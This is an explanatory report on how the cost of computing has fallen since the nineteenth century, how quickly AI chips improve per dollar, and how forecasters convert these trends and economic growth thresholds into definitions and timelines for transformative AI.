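# Computing price-performance, world economic growth and forecasts of transformative AI

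## Doubling times, growth rates and what counts as transformative AI

Computing price-performance is the amount of computing power a dollar buys. It has doubled every few years for decades, while the world economy, at its recent pace, takes more than twenty years to double. Transformative AI roughly means AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The price of computing helps forecasters estimate when a developer could afford to build such a system, and they use economic growth as a benchmark for how big its effects would have to be to count as transformative.

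The method is older than modern AI. In the 1990s Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others estimated how much computing the human brain does, followed the falling price of computers, and asked when a machine of that power would cost $1,000 or $10,000. Their answers tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), recounted this history in an interview, Filan's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). Her 2020 draft report also counted the computing needed to find the program, which is far more than the computing needed to run it and which the earlier forecasts had mostly left out.

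### Units of computing and of output

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step on numbers that a computer holds in fractional form, such as multiplying 3.7 by 2.15. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does each second. People often confuse the two, which differ in the same way as miles and miles per hour. Developers measure a whole training run in FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP/s. A person doing one calculation every second would need 31,688,765 years to match what a machine running at a quadrillion FLOP/s does in one second, according to Indiana University's *Understand measures of supercomputer performance and storage system capacity*.

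An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic used in AI, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind, and Google's TPU is another. They are fast because they do many calculations at once, even if each one is relatively slow.

A chip's speed also depends on its number format, which sets how many bits it uses to store each number. The 32-bit format, FP32, keeps about seven significant digits. FP16, FP8 and FP4 keep fewer, which lets the chip do more operations per second. One chip therefore has several FLOP/s ratings, and comparing an old chip's FP32 rating with a new chip's rating in a lower-precision format will overstate progress. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses FP32 throughout for this reason.

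Prices in constant dollars are adjusted for general inflation to the price level of one stated year. If a cup of coffee goes from $2 to $3 while every other price also rises by half, its price in constant dollars has not changed. The adjustment makes progress in chips look slightly faster, because a chip that sells for the same number of dollars after a year of inflation has become cheaper in constant dollars. The research group Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% without the adjustment.

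The basic measure of the world economy is gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all the final goods and services the world produces in a year. Counting only final goods and services avoids double counting, so a loaf of bread is included but the flour in it is not added separately. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), a post for general readers, Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, equivalently describes GWP as the number of people in the world times their average income, since what one person spends on a haircut is income for someone else. The world can double its output by having twice as many people or by making each of them twice as rich, and historically it has done some of both.

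### From a growth rate to a doubling time

Suppose a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, so that 30% growth means g = 0.30. After one year it is (1 + g) times its starting size, after two years (1 + g)², and after t years (1 + g)^t. It has doubled at the time T for which

(1 + g)^T = 2.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives T × ln(1 + g) = ln 2, and so

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

At 30% annual growth, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln 1.30 = 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 years. Conversely, a quantity that doubles every T years grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 each year. A common shortcut for finding the doubling time is to divide 70 by the percentage growth rate. This works well at 3.1%, where it gives 22.6 years instead of the true 22.7, but poorly at 49%, where it gives 1.4 years instead of 1.7.

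The formula puts chips and economies on the same scale. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026, as ABC News reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The middle rows of the table show two rates that forecasters use to define transformative AI.

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Doubling time | Multiple after 20 years |
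|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | World output, IMF forecast for 2026 | 22.7 years | 1.8 |
| 20% | Low end of Cotra's range for transformative AI | 3.8 years | 38 |
| 30% | Davidson's threshold for explosive growth | 2.6 years | 190 |
| 49% | AI-chip performance per constant dollar since 2023 | 1.7 years | 2,900 |

Chip price-performance grows 49% a year, about sixteen times as fast as the world economy. If both rates compounded for twenty years, the economy would not quite double, while a constant dollar would buy 2,900 times as much computing. The 2,900 figure is an arithmetic illustration and should not be read as a prediction, because the 49% rate is based on only three years of sales data.

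Doubling times are also sensitive to small changes in growth when growth is low. The world economy grew 3.5% in 2025, and at that rate it would double in 20.1 years. A drop in growth of less than half a percentage point, which an oil shock can cause, would add 2.6 years, as long as the economy would take to double at 30% growth.

The two trends measure different things, even when they are expressed on the same scale. A doubling of chip price-performance means that the same money buys twice as much computation, whereas GWP doubles when the total value of everything the world produces doubles, including food, housing, surgery and films. Whether cheaper computation leads to more output is a question about economics and AI that a conversion formula cannot settle.

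### How large a change counts

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This original definition set no numerical threshold, and Karnofsky admitted that it leaves a great deal of room for judgement. He added a more detailed test, which an AI system could pass in any of several ways. It could do, unaided, everything that human scientists do to develop a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform the tasks that make up most full-time jobs, or that earn more than half of the world's wages, for about the cost of human workers. Or it could drive the transition directly, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

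The definition is deliberately broad, so a system might lack many human abilities and still qualify if it changed the world enough. This breadth means that economic statistics may not show whether AI has been transformative. A state that used AI to watch and control its whole population could be as sharp a break with the past as the steam engine, yet world growth might stay at 3%.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser, also at Open Philanthropy, complained that most people who encountered the definition imagined something too small, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. *The Transformative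 Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets a similar threshold. It says that AI had already made widespread surveillance possible for anyone with enough money, but that effects of that size still fell far short of Karnofsky's standard.

In her interview with Filan, Cotra counts AI as transformative if it makes growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. By the conversion formula, annual growth would rise from 2.8% to 32%. In her report she uses a looser range, GWP growth of about 20 to 30% a year. At 20% the economy takes nearly four years to double, so she plainly meant "ten times" as a round figure.

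Her forecast concerns a system that would double the economy within a couple of years if it were introduced into today's world. As a stand-in for its arrival, she uses the date at which a developer could afford the computing to train it. A developer might train such a model years before statisticians recorded 20% growth, or growth might accelerate earlier by another path, such as through many specialised systems. The exact threshold may matter less to her dates than it seems. A 2022 guide to her report, published by Epoch AI, suggests that she would probably have used the same estimates of the computing required under a somewhat different definition.

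Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, needed a more precise threshold because he was asking whether economic history and growth theory rule out such a change. He defines explosive growth as GWP growth above 30% a year. His post for general readers illustrates this by imagining past changes at ten times the speed. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes, which would have taken seven years at that pace. Going from the first commercial mobile phone, in 1983, to 3.5 billion smartphone users would have taken four. Some fields could stagnate while others advanced quickly, as long as total output grew fast enough. Davidson adds that none of this need be good for anybody.

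Explosive growth describes the economy, whatever the cause, while transformative AI is a kind of technology. A new energy source could in principle bring about explosive growth without AI, and an AI system could meet Karnofsky's definition even if explosive growth didn't occur.

### Why ten times

The best support for the factor of ten is historical, since neither Cotra nor Davidson derives it from a theory. In the data series that Davidson uses, which his colleague David Roodman assembled, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Those rates correspond to doubling times of about 2,300, 230 and 23 years. If the shift to industrial growth multiplied the growth rate by ten, a transition "comparable to" the industrial revolution ought to multiply it by about ten again, to 30%. The early figures are very uncertain, as Davidson says, and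 growth may have been roughly flat from 5000 BCE to 1500.

In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted two million years of world output with a sequence of steady growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. By his estimate, each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. If growth sped up by that factor again, a doubling time of 22.7 years would fall to 83 days. Hanson considered the pattern only weakly suggestive, but a tenfold speed-up looks cautious by comparison.

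A high threshold is also practical, because ordinary good fortune should not be enough to reach it. India's economy grew 7.7% in 2025, so a large country can grow by 6 or 7% with existing technology, and if the world economy grew that fast, people would argue at length about the cause. No such argument would arise at 30%, which world growth has never approached. The drawback is that the threshold excludes changes that most economists would find astonishing. If AI raised world growth from 3% to 6% and held it there, the economy would more than triple in twenty years, but the AI would still fall well short of Cotra's threshold.

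### The chain from dollars to output

Forecasts that connect computing price-performance to economic growth share a line of reasoning: money buys computing, computing helps determine what AI can do, AI replaces or assists workers and researchers, and economic output changes as a result. Each step depends on a separate assumption.

The size of the largest affordable training run depends on price-performance, which is how much computing a dollar buys, and on how much someone will spend. The assumption is that chips will keep improving at roughly their past pace. In Cotra's model, the price of computing falls exponentially at a steady rate for a long time before levelling off. A later draft report, which *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* summarises, replaces this steady path with a model of research from growth economics in which each further improvement takes more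 effort than the last.

Computing produces ability mainly through training, which Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* likens to a massive amount of trial and error. Training costs more as the model gets bigger and the task more complex. The forecaster assumes that computing is the scarcest ingredient, though training data and good methods also matter. Cotra grants that a shortage of data or suitable training environments could delay transformative AI even when the computing is affordable. Algorithmic progress is any improvement that reaches the same result with fewer FLOP. Forecasters account for it by multiplying the FLOP actually used by the accumulated gain, and they call the result effective compute.

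A capable AI system changes the economy only when people use it, and its effect depends a good deal on whether it assists workers or replaces them. A laptop needs a user, so the ten-billionth laptop adds very little, but a system that can also do the user's job does not have that limit. The highest growth forecasts assume that AI can replace people in nearly all jobs, including research. Current estimates of AI's reach often don't clearly separate assistance from replacement. In October 2026, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said that AI would affect around 40% of the world's jobs. ABC News reported that this figure covered jobs that AI augments as well as jobs that it downgrades or eliminates.

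The last step is for output to rise in response. This assumes that nothing else holds it back for long, whether a shortage of energy or materials, a law, or remaining tasks that only humans can do and that delay everything else. If the assumption holds, the extra output can pay for more chips and more research, which feeds back into the first step of the chain.

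## How the cost of computing has fallen since the nineteenth century

The record of computing per dollar starts with clerks who added columns of figures by hand. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) combined data on 253 devices, including the abacus, mechanical adding machines, 1960s mainframes and a Dell desktop, into a single series running from 1850 to 2006. Over that period the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, and nearly all of the fall came after the Second World War.

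### What counts as a computation

Nordhaus measures computing power relative to a person calculating by hand. One unit is the power to add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. A machine that does the same work a thousand times faster has a thousand units.

The cost of computing is hard to compare over time because people have used machines for different work in different periods. Ideally Nordhaus would have tracked the price of every task people gave to computers and weighted each by its economic importance, but nobody kept such records. So he used whatever test suited the machines of each period and linked the results into a single series.

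Before about 1944 the test is addition, because almost every commercial machine did nothing else. One of his sources is a 1909 publication by the Burroughs adding machine company, in which a clerk takes nine minutes to add up by hand what he can add in a minute and a half with the machine. For early electronic computers Nordhaus drew on formulas that combine several properties. One comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec:

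computing power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8).

The numerator approximates how much information the machine handles in one operation. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For machines since the 1980s he relied on benchmarks, fixed sets of programs run on many computers. The benchmark he used for the newest machines includes playing chess, compiling code, recognising faces and simulating a car crash.

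These tests are linked through a reference machine, the VAX 11-780, a minicomputer that computer scientists treat as a standard. It is about 150 million times as powerful as a person, so a computer that scores 1,000 times as high on a modern benchmark is about 150 billion times as powerful as a person. Small errors could build up across these linked comparisons, so Nordhaus had the economist Ray Fair time a Dell computer on a trillion plain additions and 100 billion multiplications. By Moravec's formula, the Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person. The linked tests gave 410 billion, a small difference relative to the total increase in computing power.

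The choice of benchmark matters more. Nordhaus found that performance per dollar grew 86% a year from 1992 to 2002 on his own measure, but 68% on a test built around ordinary office software. But every test leaves out tasks that earlier machines could not do at all, such as simulating a car crash in 1900, so in that respect his series understates progress.

Price-performance depends on cost as well as speed. To convert a machine's purchase price into a cost per operation, Nordhaus first estimated the cost of owning it for a year. He assumed that the owner forgoes 10% interest, after inflation, on the money spent and that the machine loses 10% of its value. A $1,000 computer therefore costs $200 a year, or ten cents an hour over 2,000 working hours. He added estimated running costs, then divided the hourly total by the number of computations the machine does in an hour. These assumptions are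 crude, but a 20% error hardly matters in a series that changes by factors of a trillion.

Nordhaus estimates in his abstract that computing has improved on manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure. The figures in his results differ slightly: 2.05 trillion for raw speed, 7.1 trillion for computing per constant dollar, and 73 trillion for computing per hour of labour. The last is the largest because wages rose faster than prices between 1850 and 2006, so an hour's pay bought more even apart from the progress in computers.

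### Slow gains, then a break in the 1940s

Mechanical calculators made little difference to the cost of arithmetic for a century. The typical machine of 1900 to 1939 was about 18 times as fast as a person and did a computation for about a fifth of the cost. Costs then abruptly began to fall faster, a change that does not show in averages over the whole period. Nordhaus's statistical test gives 1944 as the most likely date of the change, though it cannot distinguish that year from those around it. At the time, engineers were moving from mechanical calculators to relays and vacuum tubes, and soon afterwards they moved to computers that stored their own programs.

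Nordhaus states growth rates as natural logarithms, which look lower than ordinary annual rates when growth is fast. For example, his 45.1% for the decade after 1945 means that computing per dollar grew by 57% a year (e^0.451 ≈ 1.57). The table converts his estimates to ordinary rates.

| Period | Growth in computing per constant dollar, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | more than a century |
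| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

The rate in the first row is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data before 1945 are poor. Nordhaus considered only 12 of his 32 pre-1940 technologies reasonably reliable, and estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three. But errors of that size could not produce a change from almost nothing to 57% a year.

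Of the later changes in pace, only the speed-up around 1985 is as clear as the one in the 1940s. Nordhaus could not determine when the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s began or what caused it. In an earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), he had 187 devices and found breaks at 1940, 1960 and 1980. With more data, the wartime break stayed at about the same date, while the others either moved by about five years or became a gradual slowdown.

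### Moore's law counts transistors

Moore's law concerns the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip, though people often use the name for the whole fall in the cost of computing. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number engineers could fit on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he lowered his forecast. Nordhaus says he then predicted a doubling every 18 months. The investor Steve Jurvetson, in *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), says that Moore's revised figure was 24 months and that he never said 18.

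A transistor count doesn't measure computing per dollar, because it leaves out how fast the transistors switch, how well the designer uses them and what the chip costs. Computing per dollar had already been growing by more than 50% a year for two decades when Moore made his observation, on machines that mostly had no chips. Nordhaus found that between 1982 and 2001 computing power grew 18 percentage points a year faster than Moore's law would suggest. Since then, it has grown more slowly than Moore's law would suggest for ordinary processors, as chips stopped getting much faster at a single task. Evidence that transistor counts will keep doubling is therefore not enough to show that computing per dollar will keep doubling.

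### Why official prices fall more slowly

Government statistics show a much slower fall in computer prices. From 1969 to 2004 the official US index for computers and related equipment fell 17% a year relative to other prices, while Nordhaus's cost of computing power fell about 40% a year over nearly the same period. Compounded over 35 years, the official rate amounts to a fall by a factor of about 700, and Nordhaus's to a fall by a factor of about 50 million.

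Part of the gap comes from the hedonic indexes that statistical agencies often use. These estimate how much each feature of a computer adds to its price, then work out what a fixed bundle of features would cost from year to year. One official model for desktop computers, designed in 1999, included clock speed, memory, disk size and whether the machine came with speakers, but no benchmark score. If a new processor did twice the work at the same clock speed, the model could not measure the gain. Hedonic estimates can also be unstable. In one careful academic study that Nordhaus examined, the estimated fall in computer prices between 1989 and 1992 ranged from 9.7% to 36.6% a year, depending on how the researchers set up the equation.

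The rest of the gap reflects a real difference in what people are buying. In late 2005 the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 price of a Dell desktop. The remainder paid for things like the disk, the case and the software, which got cheaper more slowly. Derek Jones points out in *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* (2025) that storage and input and output equipment made up most of the cost of some older systems, and a cost-per-operation measure ignores what they do. He cites a hedonic index by the economist Robert Gordon in which mainframes became 922 times cheaper between 1951 and 1983, whereas Nordhaus's rates for those years imply a factor of about 90,000. Nordhaus's number is the relevant one for measuring how much arithmetic a dollar buys, but Gordon's is probably preferable for judging how much better off a company was with a 1983 mainframe.

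The choice of price index affects measured output because statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by the index. If customers spend the same amount on computers two years running, real computer output rises 21% with the official index and 66% with Nordhaus's. If the official index misses performance gains, the statistics understate how much the computer industry produces.

The effect on the whole economy is much smaller. As a first approximation, Nordhaus estimates it by multiplying the productivity growth of a type of equipment by its share of all capital. Computers, software and office equipment were 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000, so an equal improvement had about 23 times the effect in 2000. He also warns against treating a trillionfold gain in computing as a trillionfold gain in welfare. People bought much more computing because it was cheap, and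 the last computation they bought was worth correspondingly little to them.

### What later series found

Several researchers have measured the trend at least partly independently of Nordhaus, and the research group AI Impacts collected their estimates in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015). In a 2008 study of the requirements for emulating a human brain, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found that instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, or doubled every 1.7 years. For floating-point operations, tenfold growth took 7.7 years, or 2.3 years per doubling. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author, Rieber, extended another dataset to 2014 and found tenfold growth roughly every five years since 1940.

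The studies agree closely, but they share much of their data. Nordhaus and the dataset that Muehlhauser and Rieber extended both started from a list of machines compiled by Moravec. Sandberg and Bostrom took their data from a collection by John McCallum, which Nordhaus also used for machines up to 2003. The agreement is therefore better evidence that the arithmetic is right than that the underlying prices are. Trends measured in instructions may also overstate the progress relevant to AI, which depends on floating-point operations, where improvement was slower.

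AI Impacts also noticed a slowdown. Judging by the cheapest hardware on sale between 2011 and 2017, computing per dollar was doubling only every three to five years, a rate at which a tenfold gain would take 10 to 16 years. When Nordhaus updated his series for *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he thought that improvement in chips might have slowed over the previous decade, but that cloud computing, parallel processing and better software had made up for it in many applications.

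The most thorough extension is by Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*. They matched benchmark scores for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers, to the chips' prices, and estimated separate trends for 2000–2005, 2005–2015 and 2015–2022. The paper prints base-10 logarithms as percentages, so its rates are easy to misread. Converted to ordinary rates, the cost of computing on a CPU fell 36% a year in the first period, 19% in the second and 3% in the third. At 3% a year, computing per dollar takes 21 years to double, about as long as the world economy takes.

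The 3% figure, however, depends heavily on one of the four benchmarks it averages. On that benchmark, which measures how quickly a chip finishes a single floating-point task, the cost rose by about 15% a year. Without it, the average fall is closer to 9%. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users may have raised the price of chips that are good at such work, and the pandemic disrupted supply, although the slowdown began earlier.

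CPUs also no longer account for most of the progress. The cost of computing on graphics processors fell about 17% a year over the same period, so the overall trend depends on how much of the world's computing runs on them. Coyle and Hampton had no data on this share, so they tried several assumptions. The combined cost fell 4% a year after 2015 if graphics processors did 5% of the work by the end of the period, and 17% a year if they did half. Their conclusion that computing kept getting rapidly cheaper depends largely on assuming that graphics processors do a large share of the work. Any remaining gap with official statistics depends on the same assumption, because for CPUs alone, the official chip price index has fallen at about the same pace as theirs since 2015.

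More recent measurements have focused on AI chips. Epoch AI estimates growth of 49% a year since 2023, far above any rate Coyle and Hampton found for the years just before. This estimate covers a different product in a different market, so it does not show that computing in general has returned to its old pace.

### One curve or several?

Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil drew a bolder conclusion from much the same history. They held that computing per dollar has followed a single curve through every change of technology, and that the curve bends upward. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil plotted 49 machines by their speed per $1,000. The doubling time shrank from three years before 1950 to two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and then to one. He argued that chips were only the fifth technology on the curve, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes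 and separate transistors. Each one improves quickly and then levels off, by which time another is ready to take over. His fitted formula is

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

The year is in an exponent inside another exponent, so the growth rate keeps rising. The formula gives 0.00001 calculations per second in 1900 and about 2.5 billion in 2000.

The early part of the curve is doubtful. In a chart from his book *Robot* (1998), Moravec shows mechanical calculators improving a thousandfold on manual methods between 1900 and 1940, while Nordhaus found a factor of perhaps ten. Nordhaus's figure deserves more weight, because he started from Moravec's data, found some of it inaccurate and went back to original sources. The difference matters because a tenfold gain leaves hardly any earlier trend for the 1940s to continue, whereas a thousandfold gain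 makes that decade look like one more bend in a rising curve. The sharpest break in Nordhaus's series falls in the middle of the Second World War, although a speaker in *Transcendent Man LIVE*, a filmed conversation with Kurzweil, calls the trend "smooth and predictable" through both world wars.

Growth then fell by more than half between the late 1940s and the early 1980s, before jumping in 1985. In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray saw three separate curves in a similar chart, with doubling times of seven years, 2.3 years and one year. Three curves describe the history more accurately than a single formula, though they also miss the slow decade before 1985.

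These charts make the history look smoother than it was, partly because of how people draw them. Jurvetson, who has extended Kurzweil's chart to 2024, plots only the best machines of each date and omits thousands of others. One of his points is a prediction for 2026. The vertical axis covers 21 powers of ten, and each division is a factor of 100. Computing per dollar grew about 90-fold in the decade after 1945 and about ninefold in the decade after 1975, a difference of half a division on that axis.

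In 2001 Kurzweil also forecast that $1,000 would buy 20,000 trillion calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, around 2023. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post that defends his curve, lists chips of that year offering 52 to 129 trillion per $1,000. One reader replied that the table underrated a popular graphics card, whose most favourable rating works out at about 830 trillion per $1,000. Kurzweil's forecast was too high by a factor of between 24 and 390. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 would narrow the gap by less than a factor of two. If price-performance kept improving at the recent 49% a year, AI chips would need another 8 to 15 years to close it. That is not a bad miss for a forecast made 22 years ahead, but its direction matters because his formula assumed an acceleration that did not happen.

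The post's main argument is that slow doubling times come from looking at one technology as it levels off, and that a new one will put computing back on the curve. Graphics processors did take over as CPUs slowed, which gives the argument some support. But the argument also makes the curve very hard to refute, because any slowdown can count as the end of a technology. The curve implied a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023, which would have multiplied computing per dollar by more than nine in three years. At the rate Epoch AI measured for AI chips, it would multiply by 3.3 in the same period. Another reader pointed to Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware of each date, where a hundredfold gain took six years from 1997, the next took nine and the one after that took eleven. AI Impacts considers that list poorly sourced, but it covers the switch to graphics processors and shows no return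 to the curve.

Extrapolating recent exponential growth has also produced large errors. A forecaster in 1985 who extended the previous decade's growth would have expected computing per dollar to rise 75-fold by 2005, but by Nordhaus's estimates it rose about 740,000-fold. A forecaster in 2005 who extended Coyle and Hampton's rate for CPUs over the previous five years would have expected a 2,000-fold gain by 2022, but the actual gain was about tenfold.

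## How quickly AI chips improve per dollar

Between 2023 and 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more computing performance each year, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI estimated this from the sales and prices of 24 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% a year, or doubling times between 2.3 and 1.4 years. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (November 2026) gives the same figure, although the data behind it stop at the end of 2025. Studies of longer periods mostly find slower growth, between 26% and 41% a year. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which chips researchers count, what price they use and how they rate a chip's speed.

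### What the average dollar bought

Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the chips sold in a quarter and divides by what they cost:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of a chip × units sold) / Σ (price of a chip × units sold).

The sums include every chip in the data, with prices in constant 2025 dollars. The result is the average of the chips' performance per dollar, weighted by each chip's share of spending. A chip that few people buy hardly affects this average, and the average can rise quickly even when no chip gets better.

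In the first quarter of 2025, for example, average performance per dollar across Nvidia's H100, H200 and GB200 chips rose by a third, almost entirely because buyers switched to the newer GB200. Nvidia is the American company that dominates the market. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers spent $19.6 billion on the H100 and H200, then its standard chips, and $7.7 billion on the GB200, which gave about 1.9 times as much performance per dollar. One quarter later, they spent $8.7 billion on the older chips and $19.8 billion on the GB200.

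Performance here means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, scores 16,000 trillion bit-operations per second either way. Without this adjustment, a chip's score would double whenever its designers added support for numbers half as long. US export rules use the same measure, called Total Processing Performance, to decide which chips companies may sell to China.

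Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. The averages below are calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each chip.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 0.92 | 0% |
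| 2023, fourth | 0.89 | 0% |
| 2024, second | 0.98 | 0% |
| 2024, fourth | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025, second | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025, fourth | 2.32 | 79% |

The jump was nearly over by the end of 2025. The average rose only about 2% in the final quarter because most buyers had already switched to the new generation of chips. A forecaster using the data available in mid-2024 would have concluded that progress had almost stopped, and one using only the following year's data that performance per dollar doubles annually. The 49% figure averages a slow period and a fast one, so it covers little more than a single change of generation.

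Some of the gain came from price changes and export rules rather than better chips. The H100's performance per constant dollar rose 25% over the period because Epoch AI's price for it fell from $30,000 to $26,000 while other prices rose. Nvidia designed the H20 for sale in China under the export rules, and it gives about a third of an H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for about 10% of all spending in late 2024 and none a year later. Leaving it out would raise the average for the third quarter of 2024 by 8%, so a small part of the later jump came from the H20 dropping out of the data.

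### Two checks on the 49%

The simplest check compares the first and last quarters. Performance rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, a factor of 2.5, over 11 quarters or 2.75 years. The implied annual growth is

2.5^(1/2.75) − 1 = 40%,

which means a doubling every 2.1 years instead of every 1.7. Epoch AI got 49% by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all twelve quarters. That line starts 22% below the actual value for the first quarter and ends only 8% below the actual value for the last, so it climbs more steeply than a line drawn between the two.

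The fitted rate is probably the better summary, because the first quarter of 2023 was unusual. Nvidia had only begun to sell the H100 in volume, and 31% of spending went to chips other than the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. Much of that 31% went to other designers' chips, including Google's cheap in-house ones. Starting the comparison one quarter later changes the result by eight percentage points, to 48% a year, so the comparison is weak evidence on its own. Epoch AI's confidence interval comes from refitting the line to random resamples of the quarters, so it reflects uneven growth but not any errors in the prices or speed ratings.

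A second check goes back to 2016, when Nvidia launched the P100. In 2025 dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at launch and has roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. Since log₂ 37 is 5.2, performance per dollar doubled 5.2 times in nine years, or once every 1.7 years. This closely matches the fitted trend, but with only two chips, the result depends heavily on how each is rated.

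### Nvidia's chips since 2007

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers a much longer period but only one company. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 datacentre GPUs that Nvidia released up to 2025 and fitted an exponential trend to each property. They argue that a study of AI computing should concentrate on these chips because Nvidia has over 90% of the datacentre GPU market.

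| Property | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth per dollar, per year | Doubling time per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (FP16) | 62% | 1.43 years | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit speed (FP32) | 51% | 1.67 years | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.3 years | 9% | 8.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years | 8% | 9.2 years |
| Release price | 15% | 5.03 years | n/a | n/a |

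Rising prices offset a large part of the improvement in chip speed. The 16-bit speed of new chips doubles in less than a year and a half, but their 16-bit speed per dollar takes two years to double. The effect is clearer among the most powerful chips of each year, for which buyers pay extra. Their 16-bit speed grew faster, at 69% a year, but their prices rose 23% a year, and their performance per dollar improved two to three percentage points more slowly than that of the whole range.

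The per-dollar rates are not adjusted for inflation, and adjusting them would add about three percentage points. The 16-bit rate would then be roughly 44% a year, fairly close to Epoch AI's 49%, even though Del Sozzo and colleagues weighted every chip equally and used data going back eighteen years.

The 16-bit rate may still overstate steady progress. Nvidia's chips had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic until 2016, so the researchers used the 32-bit speed for older chips instead. In 2017 Nvidia also added Tensor Cores, units that multiply small grids of numbers in one operation. Together these changes raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Spread over eighteen years, a one-off tenfold gain equals about 14% a year, a large share of the measured growth.

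Prices are the weakest part of the data. Nvidia does not usually publish a price for its best datacentre chips, and large customers negotiate their own deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues found no usable price for about a third of the chips and dropped them from the per-dollar analysis. They describe the release price of such a chip as more a theoretical notion than a published number.

### What the older studies found

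In 2022 Epoch AI studied 470 GPU models that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021, including many made for gaming. Their 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 models that researchers had used for machine learning and 2.95 years for the top GPUs of each month.

This settled some of the disagreement in earlier work, which gave estimates from 1.5 to 4.4 years. The 1.5-year figure came from the Median Group, a research organisation. Epoch AI found mistakes in the group's data, which the group later corrected. A 2019 study by Bergal got 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic but 1.8 years for a fast kind of 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI doubted the 1.8-year figure, which came from only nine data points.

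Epoch AI suspected that the faster rate for machine-learning GPUs partly reflected AI laboratories starting to buy better GPUs. Early researchers might have used whatever card was in the office, while later ones bought the best card available. The sample also had only 26 models, so the confidence interval for the doubling time was wide, from 1.54 to 3.13 years, and the difference from the full dataset was not statistically significant. Epoch AI therefore preferred 2.5 years as its summary estimate and called any doubling time below two years implausible.

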